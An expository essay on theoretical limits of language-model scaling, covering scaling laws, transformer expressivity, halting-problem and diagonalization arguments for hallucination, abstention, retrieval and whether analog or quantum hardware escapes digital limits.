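# Theoretical limits on scaling language models, and whether they apply beyond current architectures

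## What does it mean to say that scaling has a fundamental limit?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Over the past decade, developers have improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power, a practice called scaling. Many theoretical papers argue that some failures will remain no matter how far models are scaled. Some of these arguments apply to every computer program, and others only to a single layer of one kind of neural network.

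### What developers scale, and what loss measures

Three of the four quantities that developers can scale are parameters, training data and training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million of them in 2018, and its successors have grown by orders of magnitude. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set the parameters. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

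The remaining quantity is the compute that a model uses while answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from using more of this compute and from further training after the main run, and less from model size alone. Much of the extra compute goes into a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model produces and then takes as input before it answers. A theorem about models that answer immediately may not hold for a model that first produces thousands of intermediate tokens.

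Researchers track progress in training by the loss, the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ the probability that the model gave to the right one. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit of surprise, a probability of 1/8 three bits. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls with size and data. The best-known one, the Chinchilla law, has the form

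$$\text{loss}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much more of each resource a given improvement costs. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which stays however large $N$ and $D$ become. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, interprets it as the uncertainty about the output that remains for a perfect predictor with the same input. Nobody can be sure which word follows "my favourite colour is". A positive $E$ is therefore no sign of a defect in the model, and it does not reveal which tasks the model will get wrong.

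### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what this architecture can compute, set out the procedure. The program first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, the attention mechanism scores each position against itself and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the vectors in those proportions; a small network then transforms each result separately. From the last vector of the last layer the model derives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability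 of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The number of layers does not grow with the length or difficulty of the question. A hard problem therefore gets as many successive steps per token as an easy one, and only further tokens add more. The text so far determines the probabilities, so chance enters only when the system picks the next token, often at random from the likelier candidates.

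Other architectures process text differently. A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time, updating an internal state with each token. A state-space model also keeps a fixed-size memory, usually with an update rule simple enough for hardware to process many positions in parallel during training. A diffusion model for text starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several rounds.

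### Turing machines and computable functions

The broadest arguments ignore architecture and treat a language model as a program. They rely on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A function is computable if some Turing machine, for every input, stops with the right output on its tape. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern computer with unlimited time and storage computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. Every deterministic language model therefore computes a computable function, whatever its architecture or training data.

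Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in all cases. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model must err on infinitely many cases. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest, and the combination would solve the halting problem.

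### Four claims that share one word

The strongest claim is that no program can do the task, as with the halting problem. A related claim is that the input lacks information the task requires. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) derives upper bounds on the chance of recovering a speaker's meaning from the words alone, and the bounds hold for any way of representing the text. Extra context can resolve part of the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning, but it can't make the halting problem solvable by a program.

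A weaker claim is that one class of systems cannot do the task. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng et al., 2024) studies function composition, which means chaining facts, such as finding Frédéric Chopin's father and then the father's date of birth. It proves that a single transformer layer must sometimes fail at this when the number of possible items exceeds the layer's parameters. The paper states that its result applies to one layer and gives an error probability above zero but below one. The result does not rule out a deeper transformer, or a database, finding the date.

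In other cases the task is possible, but the resources it requires grow too fast. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) adds in its full title "but only if they have lots of training data", and its experiments suggest that longer chains of facts also require more layers. Whether such a requirement amounts to a limit depends on how fast it grows and what resources are available. A requirement that doubles with every added step soon exceeds any available resources, while one that grows in proportion to the number of steps may be manageable.

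Finally, "limit" is used to describe test results. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that in early 2023 GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. These results describe one model at one date. By July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Failures of this kind can also come from a poor encoding of the input, which a tester could easily mistake for a limit of the architecture. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. With extra information about the position of each digit, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without it.

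Papers often mix these claims. Mohsin and colleagues list the halting problem, weak use of long documents, and poor alignment between images and words together as "fundamental limits." No training method can make the halting problem solvable, but a better one might fix the other two, and a proof about halting is no evidence that it won't.

### The five parts of a limit theorem

A limit theorem specifies a class of systems, a task, a standard of success and the resources allowed. It may also rest on an unproved conjecture. A toy example makes it easy to change one of these parts at a time. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) provides one from the debate about whether machines understand. A person who cannot add is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. One book contains the sum for every possible list, which would take 10^200 entries, far more than there are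 atoms in the universe. Another book, no longer than a pamphlet, explains how to add column by column and carry, and it works for every list.

A lookup table with a finite number of entries cannot give the right sum for every pair of whole numbers, because there are infinitely many pairs.

The conclusion reverses if the class of systems is procedures rather than tables. The pamphlet, given enough paper, handles every pair, so the limit applies to tables and not to addition itself. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives an impossibility result only for models that receive a task through prompts alone, and suggests that images or an external memory may loosen it. The class can also be narrowed to the networks that training actually produces. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues,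 2023) separates whether any parameters would let a network do a task, which is expressivity, from whether training finds them, which is trainability. Training cannot succeed if no such parameters exist, and it may never reach them even if they do.

The task matters as much, including how long its inputs can be. A table of 10,000 entries can hold the correct answer for every pair of numbers with at most two digits. Most theorems about transformers apply only if inputs can be of unlimited length, and a sceptic can fairly object that every real model has a maximum input length. Strobl and colleagues answer that this maximum keeps rising and that some predicted failures already appear on short inputs. In experiments, transformers failed to learn parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols. This is good evidence that the limit on parity matters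 for short inputs, but it does not establish that other theorems about unlimited length apply to them.

A model that fails on infinitely many inputs can still fail rarely in use. A table of a million entries covers all pairs of numbers below 1,000. If 999 out of 1,000 questions that people ask fall in that range, the table gets only one question in a thousand wrong, even though it is wrong on infinitely many pairs. Suzuki and colleagues show the same for hallucination, which they define as any output outside a specified set of acceptable ones. They accept the proof that every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, but also prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. The error rate depends heavily on which questions people ask. If all of Levesque's 10^200 lists were equally likely, a table with room for 10^20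 of them would almost never contain the one that was asked for.

Whether a task is impossible or merely impractical depends on the resources allowed. If the table can grow with the numbers, it can handle any given length, but pairs of $n$-digit numbers need $10^{2n}$ entries, a hundredfold increase per digit. If the person with the pamphlet is allowed only 100 steps, the method fails on 200-digit numbers, since there is no time even to read them. For transformers, the resources that matter most are numerical precision and the length of the chain of thought. If precision grows slowly with the input (as the logarithm of its length) and the model answers at once, it can solve only problems in the class TC0, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. With a chain of thought whose length may be any fixed power of the input length, transformers with a simplified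 form of attention solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. A theorem that assumes unrealistic resources may not describe real models. For example, transformers with fixed precision provably cannot recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, although trained transformers do so in practice. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives this mismatch as a reason for letting precision grow.

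The toy theorem is proved by counting and doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the task were to find the prime factors of a large number quickly, the theorem would have to assume that factoring is hard, because nobody has proved that no fast method exists. Many results about transformers are conditional in the same way. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open.

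Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit without such a conjecture in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They showed that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in sequence over an input of length $n$ if the product of its number of attention heads, vector length and bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. This threshold is very low. For one layer and a million tokens it is about 2.4, while a layer with 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers has a product above 65,000. The theorem is a real advance in method, but it excludes no practical model at present sizes.

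### The assumptions that carry the arguments

Five assumptions recur in this literature, and each could fail for some future system. One is that the system runs on digital hardware. Proofs about computable functions apply to anything a Turing machine can simulate, so they might not apply to a device that stored and combined exact real numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that unlimited precision can make a transformer much more powerful in theory, but that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic.

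Suzuki and colleagues assume determinism for simplicity and for comparison with earlier proofs, but deployed systems often sample their output. The results about TC0 depend on the assumption that the number of parallel steps is fixed. This describes a transformer that answers immediately, but it fits poorly with a long chain of thought or with a recurrent network, which takes more successive steps as the input gets longer.

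The argument that early mistakes spoil what follows is based on left-to-right generation. Majumdar argues that generating text in this order lowers reliability below a ceiling set by the task, and claims that the ceiling applies to every architecture, including diffusion models. A training-data bound like Cheng and Cotterell's applies to any learner, however large, that has only the text, but a learner that also sees what the speaker is pointing at has information that the bound doesn't include.

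## Do computability proofs bind every model that runs as a program?

Claims about every language model that runs on a digital computer, whatever its architecture, size or training data, rely on two proofs. One uses the halting problem and applies to every program. The other, diagonalization, constructs a task that every model on a given list gets wrong for at least one input. This result is weaker than its best-known applications to language models suggest, because the task depends on which models are on the list.

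### A table of three models and three questions

Suppose there are only three models, A, B and C, and each answers every question with yes or no. Asking all three models the same three questions then produces nine answers.

| | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 11 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **yes** |
| Target | no | yes | no |

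The bold entries form the diagonal, and the target, which is the function that counts as correct, takes the opposite of each one. It differs from A on 7, from B on 9 and from C on 11, so no model on the list matches it. The same method works for an infinite list if the target's answer to question $i$ is the opposite of model $i$'s answer. If a program can produce the list, another program can compute the target by finding model $i$, running it on question $i$ and reversing the result.

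Model B is right about all three numbers, but it still counts as wrong about 9 under the target function, because the recipe for that function uses only the models' answers and no arithmetic. In this proof, an "error" means a disagreement with a function that was built to differ from the models' answers.

### From universal prediction to hallucination

Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short modern version in *Solomonoff Induction*. A predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Ideally, the predictor would itself be a program and would converge on the right predictions for every sequence that a program can generate.

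No computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. For any such predictor, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities at each step and continue the sequence with a binary digit that was given a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Its loss is at least one bit per digit, while a predictor that contained the program generating the sequence would have zero loss.

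*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) relates the sequences a predictor can learn to the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Every computable sequence has a perfect predictor, which counts the digits so far and runs the generating program one digit further. But for every predictor that always outputs a definite digit, there is a computable sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, and the complexity of that sequence exceeds the predictor's by at most a fixed constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly $n$.

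Legg also proves that predictors of about this size exist, so in this setting the limit rises with program size, and larger programs can always predict more sequences. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. The theorem assumes unlimited computing time and data, so it can't be used to estimate how large a neural network has to be.

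Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply diagonalization to language models. They treat a model as a program that always stops with an answer, and they assume a truth function $f$ that gives exactly one correct answer for each input. The model learns from examples drawn from $f$. It hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one input differently from $f$. Their table therefore has a row for each model at each stage of training, after zero examples, one, two and so on.

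Their Theorem 1 states that for any list of models a program can produce, there is a computable $f$ on which every model at every stage fails at least once. Theorem 2 strengthens this to infinitely many failures. Theorem 3 applies the result to any single model, treated as a list with one entry. A survey of "fundamental limits" published a year later by Mohsin and colleagues uses the same diagonal construction for its Theorems 1 and 2 and the halting problem for its Theorem 3.

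### One failure or infinitely many

A single guaranteed error would hardly matter, since a programmer could correct it by hand. The claim that each model makes infinitely many errors is therefore important, but its proof in the preprint by Mohsin and colleagues contains a mistake. On input $k$, their target function is defined to differ from the answer of model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. The construction needs an index that returns to each model infinitely often, but $k$ is smaller than $k+1$, so the remainder is always $k$. Model 5, for example, comes up only at input 5, so the proof yields only one failure per model, as in Theorem 1.

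The theorem is true, and the construction that Xu and colleagues use for their Theorem 2 repairs the proof. On input $i$, their target differs from the answer of every model from 0 to $i$. Model 5, for example, then fails on input 5 and every later input.

This repair needs many possible answers. If the only answers are yes and no, and two models disagree, the target cannot differ from both. It can instead reverse one model's answer at a time, in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on. Every model comes up infinitely often in this order, so every model errs infinitely often.

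### Which comes first, the model or the target

A larger difficulty concerns what the theorems mean. Let $h$ stand for any program that always answers, and $f$ for any computable target. Two statements are easy to confuse:

$$\text{for every } h \text{ there is an } f \text{ on which } h \text{ errs}$$

$$\text{there is an } f \text{ on which every } h \text{ errs}$$

The upper statement is Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, and it is true. The lower one is false because, if $f$ is computable, then by definition some program returns $f(s)$ for every input $s$ and so makes no errors on $f$. In the table above, a fourth model that answers no, yes, no would match the target. An opponent could construct a new target that the fourth model gets wrong, but a fifth model would match that target.

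Xu and colleagues prove that no fixed training procedure can bring a model to match every possible target. This does not support their further conclusion that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, which they base on their formal world being part of the real one. A hospital that wants correct answers about drug doses has one target, and the theorem leaves open whether some model matches it. Theorem 3 allows a different target for each model, and a user has no reason to care about most of these targets. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, nevertheless takes the theorem as confirmation that all current and future models will hallucinate.

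One fixed target can defeat every program if the target is uncomputable. Suzuki and colleagues prove that such a target exists, by diagonalizing against all computable models at once. Every program is a finite text, so a complete list of the models exists mathematically, even though no program can print it. For the same reason, no program can compute the resulting target.

### Why the class of models has to be narrower

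The claim that no program can print the list has a short proof of its own, which Sterkenburg sets out. Call a function total if it has a value for every input. Suppose that a program could list all total computable functions on the whole numbers as $f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots$, and define

$$g(x) = f_x(x) + 1.$$

Then $g$ would also be total and computable, so it would appear on the list at some position $i$. But $g(i)$ would then have to equal both $f_i(i)$ and $f_i(i)+1$, which is impossible.

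A program can list all programs by going through all finite texts in order. But some of these programs run forever on some inputs, and no general method can determine which ones do. Diagonalization against the full list fails at such a program, because computing the target requires an output that the program never produces. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore apply only to narrower families of models.

Xu and colleagues choose models that run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length. A program can list the functions that such models compute by pairing every program with every power and stopping each run with a default answer if it reaches its step limit. The target function, which none of these models computes correctly, is computable but takes more than polynomial time, so a slower program can compute it without error.

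The result therefore separates faster programs from slower ones. One task that Xu and colleagues list is printing all strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet. For $n = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ strings, so it is obvious without any diagonal argument that no model can print them quickly. The difficulty of other tasks on the list depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly. One of these tasks is subset sum, which is deciding whether some of the numbers in a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total.

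Whether a deployed model belongs to the polynomial-time family depends on how long it can run. Xu and colleagues place all existing models in this family, which is correct for models that answer at once or have a moderate cap on their chain of thought. A model that can generate text without a length limit, or start a slow program in a code interpreter, may fall outside it.

For any family that a program can list, there is also a good predictor just outside it. Sterkenburg describes one. Give each predictor on the list a positive weight $w(i)$, with weights that add up to at most one, and average the predictions, shifting weight after each digit towards the predictors that did well. On any sequence whatever, the total loss of this mixture exceeds that of predictor $i$ by at most

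$$-\log_2 w(i) \text{ bits.}$$

If predictor $i$ starts with weight $w(i)$, the mixture gives every sequence at least $w(i)$ times the probability that predictor $i$ gives it. A predictor with a starting weight of 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence.

If a program can list the predictors and their weights, the mixture is also computable. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing over all computable predictors. This mixture is universal but not computable, and Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can be both.

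### The halting problem as a fixed target

The halting problem avoids the trouble about order, because its target exists before anyone builds a model. Suppose that a model $M$ always answers correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer can then write a program $D$ that works as follows:

1. $D$ receives the text of a program $P$.
2. $D$ asks $M$ whether $P$ stops when it receives its own text as input.
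3. If $M$ answers "stops", $D$ runs forever. If $M$ answers "runs forever", $D$ stops.

When $D$ receives its own text, it runs forever if $M$ answers that it stops, and stops if $M$ answers that it runs forever. $M$ is wrong about $D$ in either case.

The proof assumes only that $M$ is a program that always answers, so $M$ may be a transformer, a state-space model, a diffusion model or something not yet invented. In Theorem 3, Mohsin and colleagues combine this proof with the table of stored answers described earlier. The theorem is correct, so every such model errs infinitely often.

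The proof is less informative about where the errors lie. $D$ contains a complete copy of $M$. If $M$ has a trillion 16-bit parameters, the text of $D$ would take up about two terabytes, far more than a model can accept as input. The construction therefore does not supply a question that a user could ask a real model.

Short halting questions can be hard. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. But the theorem does not imply that a model must get this question wrong. If mathematicians settle the conjecture, the answer can go into the training data.

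The halting problem for programs of at most $n$ bits is formally computable, and it has a very compact solution. The solution requires only the number $H$ of these programs that eventually stop, which takes about $n$ bits to store. Given $H$, one can run all the programs in parallel until $H$ of them have stopped; the others never will. Legg uses a similar count to construct his predictors. The problem is still hopeless in practice, because no general method can find $H$ and the waiting time grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

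### Does it help to choose tokens at random?

The proofs so far assume a deterministic model, but deployed models often choose tokens at random. In ordinary software, the random numbers come from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called the seed. The output is therefore a computable function of the prompt and the seed, so the proofs apply directly.

Truly random numbers would not change the result either. The classic source is a paper of 1956 by de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, which established that coin tosses add no computable functions. Suppose that a machine with a fair coin gives the right value of some function with a probability above 1/2 on every input. An ordinary program can then work out the right value:

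1. It goes through all sequences of coin tosses, first the short ones and then longer ones.
2. It runs the machine on each sequence and records which answer comes out.
3. It adds up the probability of each answer, where a run that used ten tosses counts for 1/1024.
4. When the total for one answer passes 1/2, it returns that answer.

This simulation can take exponentially longer than the original machine, so randomness may still save time. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number is an exception in principle, because a machine can estimate more and more digits of the bias by tossing the coin, and so obtain information that no program could generate. Such a coin raises the same doubts as hardware that stores exact real numbers. A machine that tosses fair coins can write an infinite sequence that no program can generate, but nobody can choose the sequence in advance, so this does not help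 with a question that has a fixed answer.

Diagonalization also works against predictors that use randomness. The opponent in Legg's proof can estimate the predictor's probabilities by simulation and choose the digit with the lower probability. The predictor then does no better than random guessing. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to language models, which it defines as programs that compute a probability for every possible answer. On input $i$, every answer counts as correct except the one to which model $i$ assigns the highest probability. The model's chance of error is then at least the probability of that answer, which is at least $1/|Y|$ if there are $|Y|$ possible answers.

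This bound is 50% for yes-or-no questions but 0.1% for questions with a thousand possible answers. If an answer can be a text of any length, there are infinitely many possible answers and the bound falls to zero.

The result is much stronger if the target accepts only one answer, chosen because the model considers it very unlikely. Among a thousand possible answers, at least one has a probability of 0.1% or less, so the chance of error is at least 99.9%. With infinitely many possible answers, the opponent can push the chance of error arbitrarily close to 100%. Shi and colleagues also begin with a list of all probabilistic models. No program can produce that list, for the reason given above, so their target is computable only for a narrower family of models.

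Their halting proof does not need a list. It measures error by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose this error stayed below some threshold smaller than $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for all but finitely many programs. Outside those exceptions, the correct answer would always have a probability above one half. A second program could then store the answers for the exceptions in a table and pick the more probable answer for every other program. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such model exists. These proofs are shorter for deterministic models, but they do not require determinism.

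### How often would anyone meet these failures?

Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can have a negligible total probability. Their proof uses a very simple learner, the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when the same question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty text. Because there are only finitely many short texts, nearly every question that people ask will already be stored if long questions are rare and the training data is large enough. The reply is general, since the proof assumes nothing about grammar or meaning and the correct answers need not even be computable, but it offers little in practice because the learner only memorizes.

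The amount of data required is enormous. Suppose questions consist of 26 letters and a space, and 99.6% of them have at most 20 characters. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires about $2 \times 10^{34}$ training examples, far more than the number of arithmetic operations in the largest training runs. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be huge, and they prove that no learner can do much better without further assumptions about language. They present the Rote Memorizer as a tool for the proof and do not recommend building it.

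The theorem also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training. The first assumption is strong if the truth is uncomputable, because no program could then produce correct answers for all possible training questions.

Even so, the reply successfully rebuts the inference it was written to address. Diagonalization does not show how often errors occur, so it cannot explain today's error rates. Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical hallucination to the data or the algorithm, including the computing time the algorithm needs. But this does not mean that better data or algorithms would be feasible.

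### Declining to answer

Another reply is that a model can say "I don't know". *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) counts only a wrong yes or a wrong no as a hallucination. A system that always abstains therefore never hallucinates, but it is useless, so the measure that matters is how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

A simple system for the halting problem could run the given program for a million steps. If the program stops, the system answers "stops". If the program returns to exactly an earlier internal state, it will repeat forever, so the system answers "runs forever". In all other cases it abstains. This system is never wrong, and a designer can extend it with longer runs or better tests. But no extension can reduce the abstentions to a finite number, because a stored table could then supply the missing answers and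 the halting problem would be solved. A system that had to answer every time would make infinitely many errors instead.

Imamura proves a sharper result about any formal theory of arithmetic that is free of contradictions and strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always stops can say yes to every provable sentence of the theory and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on sentences that are neither. If such a program existed, the sentences to which it says yes would form a computable set that contains every provable sentence and no disprovable one, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists.

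A program can go through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof or disproof of the given sentence. It answers correctly whenever one exists, but otherwise it runs forever and never answers "I don't know". A system that must reply in finite time will therefore err or give up on some questions that do have a proof or disproof.

The obstacle disappears in weaker theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide whether any sentence in it is true. Xu and colleagues still include it among their hard tasks, because any such algorithm needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the length of the sentence and $c$ is a positive constant. A system that abstains on these sentences does so because it lacks the time to decide them.

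Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic about abstention. They accept that a model may refuse any number of questions, but argue that once it answers a question outside its training data, some target makes that answer wrong. This argument again depends on choosing the target after the model. Imamura keeps the target fixed, and a cautious program can then answer infinitely many questions without error. Users' questions also have a fixed target, so Imamura's version is a better guide to what abstention can achieve.

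### Consulting an outside source

A model may also look things up. Xu and colleagues write that their Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" when a model receives information about the target from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Shi and colleagues go further and treat retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the correct answer in one step. They prove that there is a target on which every unaided model errs but a model that consults the oracle never does. The model with the oracle succeeds by definition, because the target consists of the oracle's answers.

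A real search engine is a program with a store of documents. As long as the documents stay the same, a language model and a search engine together form one larger program. The halting proof applies to the pair as it does to the model alone, because the program $D$ would contain both. Retrieval can supply missing information, such as the result of a 2026 election for a model whose training data ends in 2025. A code interpreter supplies extra computing time, which may take a system out of the polynomial-time family, but neither tool makes the halting problem solvable. A model could also consult a person, though it is disputed whether these proofs apply to people too.

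An oracle that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would be logically consistent. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that diagonalization leads to a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A more powerful type of machine could compute the diagonal function of all ordinary programs without contradiction. By the same argument, though, it could not decide whether machines of its own type halt. Imamura's theorem about abstention also has a version for each further level of this hierarchy. Whether any physical device could reach even the first level above ordinary programs depends on what hardware can store and measure, so logic alone does not settle it.

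## Would analog or quantum hardware escape the limits of digital computers?

A device that stored and combined exact real numbers would provably solve some image reconstruction problems that no digital computer can. But this requires infinitely many correct digits, and even a little noise makes that precision impossible. Quantum computers do not need such precision. Digital computers can simulate them, so quantum hardware can save time but cannot solve the halting problem.

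### How a digital computer handles real numbers

A digital computer stores numbers as finite strings of zeros and ones. It can hold 1/4 exactly, but it has to approximate π or √2. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) starts from a definition that goes back to Turing, in which a real number is computable if some program, given any whole number $m$, returns a fraction within $2^{-m}$ of it. The numbers π, e and √2 are all computable. Most real numbers are not, because a list can contain all programs but, by the diagonal argument, no list can contain all real numbers.

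A function $f$ on the real numbers is computable if a program can turn ever better approximations of $x$ into ever better approximations of $f(x)$, with a guaranteed bound on the error each time. Square roots and exponentials are computable in this sense, but the step function, which equals 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, is not. If $x$ is 0, the program may receive the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, and must answer after finitely many of them. A tiny positive number can produce the same approximations up to that point, so the program gives the same answer for both numbers and is wrong about one of them.

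Examining the rule that generates the number does not help in general. For any program $P$, define

$$\delta = \begin{cases} 2^{-q} & \text{if } P \text{ stops after } q \text{ steps,} \\ 0 & \text{if } P \text{ never stops.} \end{cases}$$

A computer can find $\delta$ to within $2^{-k}$ by running $P$ for $k$ steps, so $\delta$ is computable. But deciding whether $\delta$ is greater than 0 means deciding whether $P$ ever stops. So no program can decide, for every pair of computable numbers, whether they are equal.

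### Recovering an image from too few measurements

In an inverse problem, a computer has to recover a signal from indirect measurements. A CT or MRI scanner records measurements $y = Ax + e$, where $x$ is the unknown image, the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. There are often fewer measurements than image points, so infinitely many images fit the data. A common method called basis pursuit selects one of them by solving

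$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|Ax-y\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $x$'s entries, and $\|Ax-y\|_2$ is the distance between the measurements that $x$ would produce and the actual ones. The method favours images in which most entries are zero. A related method, the square-root lasso, minimises $\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2$ without a separate constraint.

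The difficulty appears even with one measurement and two unknowns. Suppose that $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ must be within 0.1 of 1, and we want the solution with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$. That solution puts everything on the unknown with the larger coefficient, so it is about (0.9, 0) for coefficients 1.001 and 1, and about (0, 0.9) for 1 and 1.001. If both coefficients are 1, every way of dividing 0.9 between the two unknowns is equally good. A program that receives only approximations of the coefficients may have to answer before it can tell these cases apart. The first two solutions are about 1.27 apart, so any answer is at least 0.63 away from one of them.

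Boche and colleagues prove a general version of this for every problem size with fewer measurements than unknowns. Any program for basis pursuit has a worst-case error, measured as a distance, of at least 1/4 when $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1/4. For the square-root lasso, the worst-case error is at least 1/8 when $\lambda$ is a fraction between 0 and 5/4. In their proof, two coefficients differ by a number like $\delta$, so a sufficiently accurate solver would also solve the halting problem.

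The theorem applies to programs that must accept every matrix of a given size, so a program for one particular scanner may still exist. The worst case may also be rare. If two coefficients are random numbers between 1 and 2, they agree to within $10^{-12}$ in only about two cases in a trillion, and a sufficiently precise comparison finds the right answer in the others. Matrices with regular patterns produce ties more often.

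The theorem does rule out a general guarantee of accuracy. Many solvers improve an image step by step, and mathematicians have proved that some of them converge to a solution. But no program can determine, for every problem, when such a solver has come within a given distance of the solution, even though the resulting medical images may be excellent.

The barrier also remains for "well-conditioned" problems, in which small changes to the input should change the solution only a little. The worst-case error in this case is at least 1/10. A problem can meet Boche and colleagues' definition of well-conditioned even if its solution jumps, because the definition compares the nearest members of two sets of solutions. At a tie, the set contains (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and every point between them, so it has a member close to the solution on either side.

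### The same problems on a BSS machine

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed an idealised computer, now called the BSS machine, that stores any real number exactly. It can add two numbers, multiply them or test which is larger in a single step, so it solves the example above by comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$.

For larger problems, *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) rewrites basis pursuit in terms of polynomials. It replaces $x$ with the difference $w - z$ of two vectors with no negative entries, so that the sum of absolute values becomes an ordinary sum. It then squares both sides of the constraint to get a polynomial inequality. A method that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski can then find the minimum in finitely many steps.

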